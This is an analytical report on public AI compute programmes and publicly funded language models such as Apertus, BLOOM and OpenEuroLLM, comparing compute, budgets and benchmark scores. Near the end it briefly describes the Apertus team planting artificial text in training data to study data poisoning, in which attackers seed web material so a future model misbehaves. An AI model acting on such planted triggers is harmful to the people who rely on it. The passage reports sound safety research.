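California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud meant to support safe, ethical and equitable AI. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027, and its plan must include a platform that the state fully owns and hosts. CalCompute has not been built, and the provisions depend on the legislature funding them.

New York's Empire AI gives compute to researchers whose institutions are members. A group of universities and research institutes formed it as a non-profit, the state and private philanthropists contributed more than $400 million, and the machines are at the University at Buffalo. This arrangement allows quick decisions and steady funding, but it excludes everyone at colleges that didn't join.

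Canada's C$2 billion compute strategy funds public supercomputers, incentives for private data centres, and up to C$300 million in subsidies to help smaller companies buy the compute they choose. The subsidies cover a larger share of the bill when the provider is Canadian, which encourages companies to use domestic suppliers but still lets them use American ones.

Most of the chips India hands out belong to private companies in its discount scheme, and the government pays part of the hourly price for approved users. India could start quickly because it had no data centre to build. Users still pay something, which discourages waste but also deters people with no budget.

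### Whether public compute makes anyone independent

When NAIRR was still a proposal, AI Now and Data & Society, two research institutes that study technology's social effects, told its designers that it would strengthen the large cloud companies whose dominance it was meant to counter. Their joint submission, *Democratize AI?* (2021), argued that the government would probably have to license infrastructure from those companies, which would give them public money and train a generation of researchers on their products. It also criticised the proposal for assuming that AI research should need enormous amounts of compute, since the same companies do that kind of research best. It argued that funding methods that need less compute, or scrutiny of the industry, would do more for independence.

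Supporters of NAIRR had a practical answer to the supplier problem. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a Stanford white paper from the same year, recommended cloud credits for a quick start and public machines for the long run, on the grounds that renting equivalent hardware from a commercial cloud under heavy use would cost several times as much as owning it. The task force's final plan also called for a mix of public and commercial resources from several providers. Neither proposal addresses the argument about compute-heavy research, which includes safety research that can only be done on large models. Probably no proposal can, because the disagreement is about which research is worth doing.

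Later events support the critics' point about suppliers. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the pilot's main donors, and the House bill would make the permanent version rely on donations. Senator Cory Booker, a sponsor of the Senate bill, says it will stop a few large companies from shaping AI research alone. Yet the backers quoted by the Office of Senator Young (2026) include the Business Software Alliance and TechNet, trade groups that represent large technology companies. These groups may want more trained graduates, which would be a respectable reason, but trade groups seldom campaign for something that threatens their members, so their support makes it less likely that NAIRR will weaken the companies' influence.

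How much researchers could still do if a supplier withdrew depends on who owns the machines. If Nvidia refused to deal with public bodies from tomorrow, users of donated Nvidia cloud time would lose access when the donation ended. Indian users' access would depend on how long the hosting companies kept their chips and the agreed rates. Bristol would still have 5,448 working chips, and its researchers could carry on for years, though repairs would get harder and the machine would slowly fall behind. Buying a machine therefore gives independence only until the next purchase comes due, perhaps five or six years later.

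Europe has been less careful about its choice of vendor than its speeches suggest. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps, the supercomputer on which the Swiss trained Apertus, all use Nvidia's GH200. There are good reasons for this: most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips, and a public centre that chose something else would need staff to adapt code while its users complained. LUMI, which uses AMD chips, and Dawn, which avoids Nvidia by design, show that switching is possible, though less convenient. Both still depend on American chip designers and, ultimately, on the few factories that can make advanced chips.

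The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed public compute programmes in several countries in 2024. It warned that they can strengthen the dominant chip and cloud companies when governments only buy more of what those companies sell. Its follow-up, *Computing Commons* (2025), argues that access should be conditional on recipients returning something of public value, and that governments should fund skills, data and software alongside the chips. Such conditions could deter the start-ups that governments want to attract, since a firm that had to publish its model might prefer to pay for a private cloud. They are less likely to deter universities, which publish most of their work anyway. A programme could also reasonably require more of a recipient with 1.4 million free GPU-hours than of one with 10,000.

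Governments could also use their purchases to create new suppliers. In November 2025, the British government promised £100 million to buy AI hardware from domestic start-ups if their products meet a set standard, so that young chip firms can show investors a first customer. EuroHPC's members have paid for a European processor to be used alongside Nvidia chips in part of JUPITER. These sums are tiny next to what the leading chipmakers spend on research, and most such start-ups will probably fail. But free time on Nvidia-based machines does nothing to help governments buy the next machine from a different supplier.

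## How far public compute reaches

A government can buy from several chip suppliers and still own too few chips to counterbalance private AI companies. Checking whether it has enough requires converting units, because public programmes grant compute in GPU-hours, while researchers measure the training of commercial models in FLOP.

### Turning GPU-hours into FLOP

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

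FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. A fair assumption for the peak speed of the H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI developers bought in 2023 and 2024, is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the AI company xAI's Colossus supercomputer reached 2 × 10²⁰ with 200,000 chips of this generation, or 10¹⁵ per chip. No chip runs at its peak for long, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Pilz and colleagues assume that large commercial training runs achieve 40% of peak. The figures here use 35% because academic users have less time to tune their code. One GPU-hour is therefore 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

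The largest AIRR grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours, amounts to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (1,400,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35). Isambard-AI has 5,444 chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running nonstop for a year, they would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says that the countries in the European Future AI Initiative are planning to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, which would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each year.

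Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Public compute | FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AIRR grant | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 9% | 0.4% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | 12% |
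| EFAI's planned hours for a year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 times | 25% |

Britain's main AI machine could in principle have trained GPT-4 in four months, but would need more than eight years to train Grok 4. EFAI's first year of computing hours would be roughly enough to train Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, about two years before EFAI is due to open. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but labels the figure speculative.

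The speed assumption could be too low for the newest training methods. Developers now do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so public totals could double for a team that manages this. But the leading companies use the same method, and their runs have probably grown since Grok 4. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, based on 200,000 H100s or their equivalent running for three months.

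That is about 440 million GPU-hours. Comparing GPU-hours avoids the assumptions about precision and efficiency. One such run would take more than four years of EFAI's planned allocation and nine years of Isambard-AI's. The estimate rests on guesses about how much electrical power the company used, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

EFAI's planned hours also stay flat for five years, while compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. Faster chips would make up only part of the difference. Speed per chip in the leading supercomputers has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so even if the states replaced every chip annually, the compute from a fixed number of hours would fall by about two-thirds relative to the frontier each year. Growth at the frontier could slow, and Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint.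 But models above 10²⁶ FLOP are already becoming common. The first appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates to around 30 by the start of 2027.

### Public budgets and private spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That is about $2 billion a day. At that rate, the four firms take 22 minutes to spend as much as the NAIRR pilot's $30 million for the year. Britain's £1 billion for expanding AIRR, if spread evenly over five years, would equal about three hours of their spending each year. EU and national spending on AI Factories, averaged over 2021 to 2027, equals less than a day of their spending per year.

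The comparison is a little unfair because the companies' figure includes land, buildings and Amazon's warehouses. Much of the computing also serves customers, which a research programme doesn't have. A single site is probably a better comparison. The data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. EFAI's private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, and its planned public hours equal about 11,400 chips running continuously.

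Europe's gigafactories are the only public programme close to commercial scale. The formal call allows up to seven sites and offers up to €10 billion in EU and national funding, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. But LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d'IA* explains that only half of this is EU investment, paid in stages as the sites grow. The other half is computing time that national governments are supposed to buy, but they choose how much to buy and when, and their orders may never reach €5 billion. France has promised €100 million if one of the winning sites is French. Even the full €10 billion would equal only about six days of the four American firms' spending.

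Pilz and colleagues compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The rest had mixed ownership. The most powerful public machine they found, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost $600 million and had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion.

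Epoch AI's data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. The missing machines are mostly private, because governments announce their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the true private share is probably higher than the data show. Epoch AI finds that total private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and total public capacity 1.8-fold. Extrapolating both rates beyond March 2025 gives a public share of about 8% now, but the public machines that opened in 2025 may have slowed the decline.

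In a newer count based on chip purchases, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes all other companies and governments, so that is the most the public share could be, but the count doesn't measure it separately.

Public compute looks stronger in official rankings. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER among the ten most powerful systems in the world, based on the TOP500 list. That list includes only machines whose owners submit them, and it tests them with high-precision arithmetic that AI developers rarely need. Cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the test.

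Researchers can rent chips instead of owning them, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, can be prohibitively expensive for academics. The companies that train the leading models also rent, on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. That fleet could match Isambard-AI's yearly GPU-hours in 27 hours and EFAI's in two and a half days. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, so both times roughly double if we count only research and training.

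### Why researchers get less than the totals suggest

Isambard-AI's operators divide its time among many projects, so no team gets the whole machine for a year. In the 2026 call described in ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*, even the largest grant must last six or twelve months. A team that spreads 1.4 million chip-hours over six months has about 320 chips at any time, and would need nearly six years to train GPT-4 on them.

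The EU concentrates its compute more, but within limits. In June 2026, the Commission chose a single consortium, EUROPA, as the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which awards up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* cites a claim that this is the largest compute allocation ever offered to a European AI project. The rest of the capacity goes to other users, including climate scientists and physicists who were using these machines long before the current interest in AI.

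Training one large model also requires the chips to be available together. After each small step, the chips must exchange results and update the parameters before any of them can continue, so they need very fast connections. Supercomputing centres usually limit how many chips a job can use and for how long, so that one large job doesn't keep all the other users waiting. A long training run has to save its progress, stop and rejoin the queue. A million GPU-hours in small pieces can support a thousand useful experiments, but not a single run that needs 10,000 chips for four days.

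This could be a particular problem for EFAI. Its compute hours equal about half of JUPITER's, but they will come from several countries. Libnanews points out that the launch document names neither the sites nor each country's share. If seven countries each provided 1,600 chips, the laboratory would have seven medium-sized machines. Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across several sites, so distance doesn't rule out a joint training run. However, those companies could schedule their sites together, whereas national centres have their own queues and users.

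A GPU-hour also provides less computation on an older chip. The US government's Frontier supercomputer, which opened in 2022, has about 38,000 AMD chips that each perform 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues. An hour on one of them provides less than 40% as much computation as an hour on an H100. LUMI in Finland uses the same type of chip. If half of EFAI's hours came from machines like these, its yearly total would fall from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Isambard-AI will also fall behind, because new AI chips have become about 1.4 times faster each year at 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a machine's chips are about a fifth as fast as new ones after five years.

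Governments replace their supercomputers slowly. EuroHPC opened the tender for LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, in May 2025 and signed a €387.8 million contract in August 2026, and the machine should be running in the second half of 2027 (Hart, 2026, *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). It will have ten times LUMI's AI capacity. But the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, and if that continues, it will grow seven- to elevenfold between the tender and LUMI-AI's opening. LUMI-AI would then start out about as far behind the leaders as LUMI was when the tender opened.

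The gigafactories will take even longer. The Commission took applications until 12 November 2026 and expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Construction would start later that year and operations within 18 months, so researchers and firms will have waited for compute for more than three years after the first announcement. Some of this delay comes from fair tendering, which a private company can skip.

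### What fits inside a grant

Most AI research doesn't need a training run nearly as large as Grok 4's. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest AIRR grant could cover that and leave half its hours for experiments. Even a grant of 10,000 GPU-hours could cover training a model with a billion parameters on two trillion tokens.

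Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 33 GPU-hours in theory and perhaps a few hundred after allowing for mistakes. Researchers who want to understand how a model works can often start with one that somebody else has paid to train.

Private AI companies use much of their compute for smaller runs. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says such tests are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. According to the same article, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but wasn't judged markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If better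 methods can substitute for size, a public laboratory could help develop them without matching the largest runs.

This argument has limits. OpenAI found its methods by running experiments on hundreds of thousands of chips, so a public team that skips the giant final run still has far less compute for experiments. Some questions also need large models, because some abilities appear only in them. The argument also applies only to research. A government that wants a substitute for the best commercial models has to train something close to them.

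For many university teams, compute isn't the main constraint. When the UK government offered early time on Isambard-AI in 2025, it asked applicants for some evidence that they were held back by the scale of their compute rather than a lack of expertise. It also wanted teams that had already used GPUs for frontier research. Few university groups have trained a model on hundreds of chips, and a group that hasn't could waste much of a large grant learning how.

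EFAI could use a year's allocation of compute hours to train one model on the scale of a 2025 commercial system, if the states could find enough chips in one place. It could instead divide those hours among 71 projects, each as large as Britain's biggest grant.

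## Language models trained with public money

Several governments have used public supercomputers to train their own language models. The best documented of these is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers published their data, code, test results and some of their mistakes, so Apertus is the easiest case for studying how a public model is made and how that work differs from a company's.

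### From consortium to release

A company assigns a team and a budget to a new model, but a public project usually has to find partners first. Few universities have enough engineers, linguists and lawyers of their own, and many grants require several institutions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists a core team of 17 people, 70 other contributors, and 15 advisers and project leaders. They come from ten organisations, including a law firm.

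The consortium then needs text that it can defend using. Language models learn mostly from copies of the web, and a site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page. The Swiss team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million largest English sites in its collection and the million largest in other languages. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted everything it had from that site, back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team also masked email addresses and bank account numbers, and dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages. A company that keeps its data secret can skip most of these steps, although it may face a lawsuit later.

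The Apertus team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, and the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours. Unlike a company with its own cluster, the team shares Alps with other scientists. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, concedes in Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* that the share of public compute going to Apertus is somewhat controversial.

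Publicly funded models are trained in much the same way as private ones. The Swiss team planned to use 9 trillion tokens but went on to use 15 trillion. It switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which was about 26% faster, but the model's errors jumped after 300 billion tokens, so the team went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with 16-bit numbers. Unusually, the team left about one token in fifty out of the error calculation to keep the model from reciting its sources. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is left out, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time, and the model has little chance to learn it word for word.

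The team first tuned the model on about four million sample conversations and tasks, excluding any whose licences ruled out commercial use or redistribution. It then had the model learn from pairs of better and worse answers. This second round relied heavily on private companies' models. Five open-weight models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba wrote many of the answers. For prompts on controversial topics, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded the answers against the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles that the project drew up. In a survey, 97% of people with an opinion agreed, on average, that chatbots should follow these principles. That isn't surprising, since they include preventing harm and communicating respectfully.

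Companies mostly sell access to their models or publish only the parameters. The Swiss team published the parameters, the code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, and copies of the model saved during training, all under a licence that permits commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on openness, describes the project's data sheets as well documented but found no peer-reviewed version of the paper.

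### European models since BLOOM

BLOOM, released in July 2022, was the first large-scale public attempt to train a language model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated BigScience, the volunteer workshop that built it, and the French state granted compute worth an estimated €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) groups its contributors by task, including architecture, engineering, and evaluation and interpretability. The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, which took about 1.1 million GPU-hours. Anyone could download it, under a licence that banned certain harmful uses.

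BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, but it was trained on only about two tokens of text per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Apertus 70B. When Stanford University's HELM project ran many models through the same tests later in 2022, BLOOM was already far behind OpenAI's best available model. It scored about 30% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in English on which guessing earns 25%. Meta's OPT-175B scored about 32% and OpenAI's model about 57%.

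The next European models were much smaller. Teuken-7B came out in November 2024 from OpenGPT-X, a consortium led by the Fraunhofer institutes with about €14 million from the German economy ministry. Its training text covers all 24 official EU languages, and about half of it is not in English. In Spain, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the Salamandra models and then ALIA-40B, which has 40 billion parameters, on its MareNostrum 5 supercomputer. These models cover 35 European languages, with extra attention to Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The Spanish government funds the ALIA programme, which publishes the models' parameters.

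EuroLLM, which began as an EU-funded research project led from Lisbon, released a 9-billion-parameter model in December 2024. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes its larger successor, which covers the 24 EU languages and 11 others. The developers, who work at 13 organisations including several companies, had a grant of about 1.7 million GPU-hours. They released the parameters, the multilingual web data and the code. They claim the model performs competitively with others of similar size, which is a fairly modest claim for a model with 22 billion parameters.

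For Apertus 1.5, a major update released in July 2026, the Swiss team continued training the existing models, adding 4 trillion tokens to the smaller one and 2 trillion to the larger one. The models now accept images, can reason before answering, and can take in four times as much text at once, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), a release note from Public AI, which runs Apertus for users outside Switzerland. CSCS (2026) also mentions 16 compact versions for cheaper hardware. Apertus 2.0 is in training on thousands of chips and, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, is expected in early 2027. Its co-lead, Imanol Schlag, calls it the largest model that the team can train on its own infrastructure. He also argues that Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of Anthropic suspending Claude in June 2026 because of American export controls.

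OpenEuroLLM, the EU's own consortium, started in February 2025. Lupa.cz's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* puts its budget at about 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million), most of it grants. Charles University in Prague leads it, and the members include companies such as Aleph Alpha and LightOn. Its first model, Prelude 9B, appeared in December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. These are Nvidia A100s, a 2020 design, so the run should have taken about eight weeks. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training text, and 34 other languages make up the rest. Prelude is therefore more English than Apertus, whose training text is about 40% non-English. The developers released Prelude before tuning it, and it will not refuse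 any request.

The EU's next planned model will have at least five times as many parameters as Apertus 70B. Pala (2026), in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, reports that the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge and must build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 EU languages. The model will get far less computing time on public machines than a commercial developer would give a model of that size.

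Private companies also train models on public supercomputers. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, developed its 7-billion-parameter Olala mini model on three European supercomputers, including Jean Zay, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, says the cost of training has fallen twentyfold in three years and that companies can't rely on a few laboratories to keep giving models away. If he is right about the cost, the smaller public models will soon lose some of their purpose, because mid-sized firms can train their own.

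### Asian programmes and Ai2

Singapore has chosen a cheaper route. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to further training open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on Southeast Asian languages. The government started a two-year, S$70 million programme for this work in December 2023. More recently, the team made a version from the fully open Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that full openness matters for research in which you need to know exactly what data went into a model. This approach gives Singapore models close to the best open-weight ones, but it depends on other developers continuing to release open-weight models.

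India and South Korea give public compute to companies. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 and granted it the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. A separate academic project, BharatGen, is based at IIT Bombay. South Korea picked five teams in August 2025, all led by companies, with a budget of about 530 billion won, and told them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It eliminates the weaker teams in stages and dropped two in January 2026. One was the internet company Naver, which was dropped partly because its model reused a component from Alibaba. Most versions of Singapore's SEA-LION would also break South Korea's rule against reusing foreign components.

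Japan's economy ministry subsidises compute for companies and researchers through a scheme called GENIAC. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, used that support to train a 172-billion-parameter model, which it released with open data and code in December 2024. The institute reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was then about two years old, on Japanese tests.

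The natural comparison to Apertus is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Its OLMo models are as open as Apertus. Ai2 has a single management, works mostly in English, and until recently relied on private money. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million, about half of it public. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, released that November, took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what Apertus 70B used.

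### Scores at release

In 2025, the Apertus team ran several public models and a set of companies' open-weight models through the same tests. The table shows their scores on MMLU and Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the exam, with MMLU first in each cell. For BLOOM, the figures come from the HELM tests. The open-weight model in each row is the one that scored best in the same tests among those released by the time the public model came out.

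| Model | First release | Score (%) | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | July 2022 | 30 / – | OPT-175B: 32 / – | text-davinci-002: 57 / – |
| Salamandra 7B | Oct 2024 | 52 / 43 | Qwen2.5-72B: 87 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
| Teuken 7B | Nov 2024 | 49 / 40 | Qwen2.5-72B: 87 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
| EuroLLM 9B | Dec 2024 | 58 / 52 | Llama 3.3 70B: 88 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
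| OLMo 2 32B | Mar 2025 | 78 / 61 | Llama 3.3 70B: 88 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | 2025 | 65 / 57 | Llama 3.3 70B: 88 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
| Apertus 8B | Sept 2025 | 61 / 56 | Llama 3.3 70B: 88 / 78 | No like-for-like score |
| Apertus 70B | Sept 2025 | 70 / 63 | Llama 3.3 70B: 88 / 78 | No like-for-like score |

The closed column is mostly empty because Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested no closed models. Companies publish MMLU scores for their closed models, but they use their own prompts and scoring methods, either of which can change a score by a few points. Two other features of the table make public models look better than they are. The tests left out the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, so the real leader in each month was probably further ahead. MMLU is also an old exam on which the best models were already close to the maximum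 score, and it doesn't measure the long programming tasks on which companies now compete.

The table is unfair to public models on size, because a model with 7 billion parameters shouldn't be expected to match one with ten times as many. Compared with companies' models of its own size, Apertus 8B scores 11 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and 18 lower than Qwen3-8B. On Global-MMLU, it scores one point lower than Llama and eight lower than Qwen.

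The table leaves out Apertus 1.5 and Prelude because the tests are older than both models. The tests also didn't include ALIA-40B, SEA-LION or the Indian, Korean and Japanese models, whose developers often rely on exams in their own languages. Apertus 1.5 was released without its benchmark report, which was to follow. OpenEuroLLM publishes scores for Prelude and calls it one of the strongest open models it evaluated on multilingual tests, but that comparison excludes closed models.

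Customers report similar results. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried Apertus in a search tool for city residents, found that version 1.5 followed instructions better and was more likely to indicate when it lacked information. Its answers were still less faithful to the sources than those of commercial models, and Liip considers this the most important test. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. Federico Magnolfi, who runs Artificialy's language work, estimates that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's guess, but it is much longer than the four-month lag Epoch AI finds for the best open-weight models.

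### Where the gap comes from

Compute is the obvious explanation for the gap between Apertus 70B and the best closed models. Training Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the estimate for GPT-4 and just over 1% of the estimate for Grok 4, which came out two months earlier. But compute doesn't explain the gap to Llama. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about as much text as the Swiss team, some 15 trillion tokens, and reported using about 7 million GPU-hours, yet Llama 3.3 scored 18 points higher than Apertus on MMLU.

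The Apertus team also tested the models before tuning, and those scores help locate the problem. At 8 billion parameters, the models were almost level on MMLU, with Apertus scoring 61.6% and Llama 3.1 scoring 63.4%. At 70 billion, Apertus scored 65.2% and Llama 75.9%. The larger size therefore raised Llama's score by 12.5 points but Apertus's by only 3.6.

Something probably went wrong in the larger run. The developers think they set the learning rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter model. This setting controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They say a tight schedule kept them from trying more values at full scale, and they had tested most of their design choices on models with 1.5 billion or 3 billion parameters. A lack of compute may have hurt after all, because a company would have run more large experiments before the final run. A company would also have had staff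 with experience training models this large, which public projects rarely have and the Swiss team lacked.

Tuning accounts for most of the remaining gap between Apertus and Llama. At 8 billion parameters, Llama's score rose from 63.4% before tuning to 72.4% after it, while Apertus's fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. The team scored the tests before and after tuning differently, but the change applied to both models. At 70 billion parameters, the gap also grew, from about 11 points to 18.

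Companies have two advantages at this stage. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Most leading developers used it by late 2025, and it takes a lot of compute and engineering. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had not yet applied it to Apertus, and they give this as a reason for its weak scores in mathematics and code. The other advantage is feedback from users, which a laboratory doesn't get when it publishes model files for others to run. In September 2026 the Swiss team found a partial solution. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, now lets users of its AI assistant choose Apertus and share their feedback with the researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*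 (2026). Only Proton users who volunteer take part, so the sample will be small and unusually privacy-minded.

The delay caused by working as a consortium is harder to estimate. OpenEuroLLM needed 22 months to release an untuned 9-billion-parameter model, while Ai2, which has a single management, released two generations of complete models in the year to November 2025. But OpenEuroLLM also had to hire staff, apply for time on several supercomputers and collect text in dozens of languages, and nobody has published how much of the delay came from coordination. The Swiss consortium had less to coordinate, with ten organisations, half as many as OpenEuroLLM, and two universities in charge. The supercomputing centre was a partner from the start, so the consortium didn't have to apply to a separate body for computing time. EUROPA is led by a company, which looks like an attempt to avoid coordination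 delays.

### Did copyright compliance cost much?

Leslie Teo and the engineers at Artificialy both say that openness lowers a model's quality because it rules out some data. They are surely right in principle, but the Swiss results suggest that the loss was small.

The 8-billion-parameter model is the best evidence on how leaving out opted-out sites affects performance. Its training text excluded every site in the top two million that had opted out, yet it came within two points of Meta's 8-billion model on MMLU before tuning and beat it by three on Global-MMLU. In a separate study, Fan and colleagues (2025), from the same project, trained small models with and without such sites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but a loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where the large publishers had opted out, which could matter a good deal to a hospital.

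The team's own experiment on the tuning data found a larger but narrower effect. The team tuned an early 8-billion-parameter model on a standard collection of examples, once in full and once without the examples whose licences were too restrictive, and ran both versions through 13 tests. The average score fell from 46.6% to 43.5%. Two versions of MMLU account for the whole drop, and the average on the other 11 tests was almost the same, at 45.5% and 45.6%. On the stricter version of MMLU, the score fell from 51% to 25%, which is what guessing would earn. The deleted examples had probably taught the model to give answers in the form the test accepts, since changing the tuning data would not make it forget half of what it knows. The developers accept the drop as a trade-off between compliance and capability, but most of it may come from the model no longer answering in that form.

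The developers mostly met their aim. They can show which sites they removed and why, which very few other developers can do. To test whether the model would recite its training text, they planted passages from out-of-copyright books in it, repeating some up to 128 times. The model rarely reproduced these passages, though the developers also describe some failures. Outside reviewers are fairly positive. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary document 87 out of 100 for transparency, but only 48 for the clarity of its general information.

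The filter follows only machine-readable requests from site owners, which is a narrower standard than respecting copyright. It treats a site without a robots.txt file as having consented and ignores opt-outs made after January 2025. A newspaper that blocks crawlers may still have its articles in the data if another site copied them. Authors who never controlled a website cannot opt out.

A company could also respect opt-outs with a similar loss of quality. This may be the most useful result for regulators, because developers who say they can't build a good model without ignoring opt-outs now have to explain how a public model that respected them came close to an equivalent Meta model before tuning.

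### What researchers gained

Open-weight models from companies are usually better than these public ones, and researchers can inspect their parameters but not their training data. With the training data, a researcher can check whether a model solved a problem itself or was trained on the solution, and can trace a false claim it makes to the pages the claim came from.

The Apertus developers also used the training run as an experiment. Besides the planted book passages, they added a small amount of artificial text to study data poisoning, in which an attacker places material on the web so that a future model will misbehave. Exactly what they planted and when is public, so anyone can look for its effects in the finished model. Outsiders can't do this kind of safety research on a company's model, and it is a small example of capacity that would not have existed without public money. However,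 a model two years behind the leading ones may react differently to poisoning.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, let researchers see when a skill or bias first appears, which they could only guess from the finished model. Prelude has the most complete published records of the European models, including its training logs. Its developers were still preparing the data from the last training phase when they announced the model.

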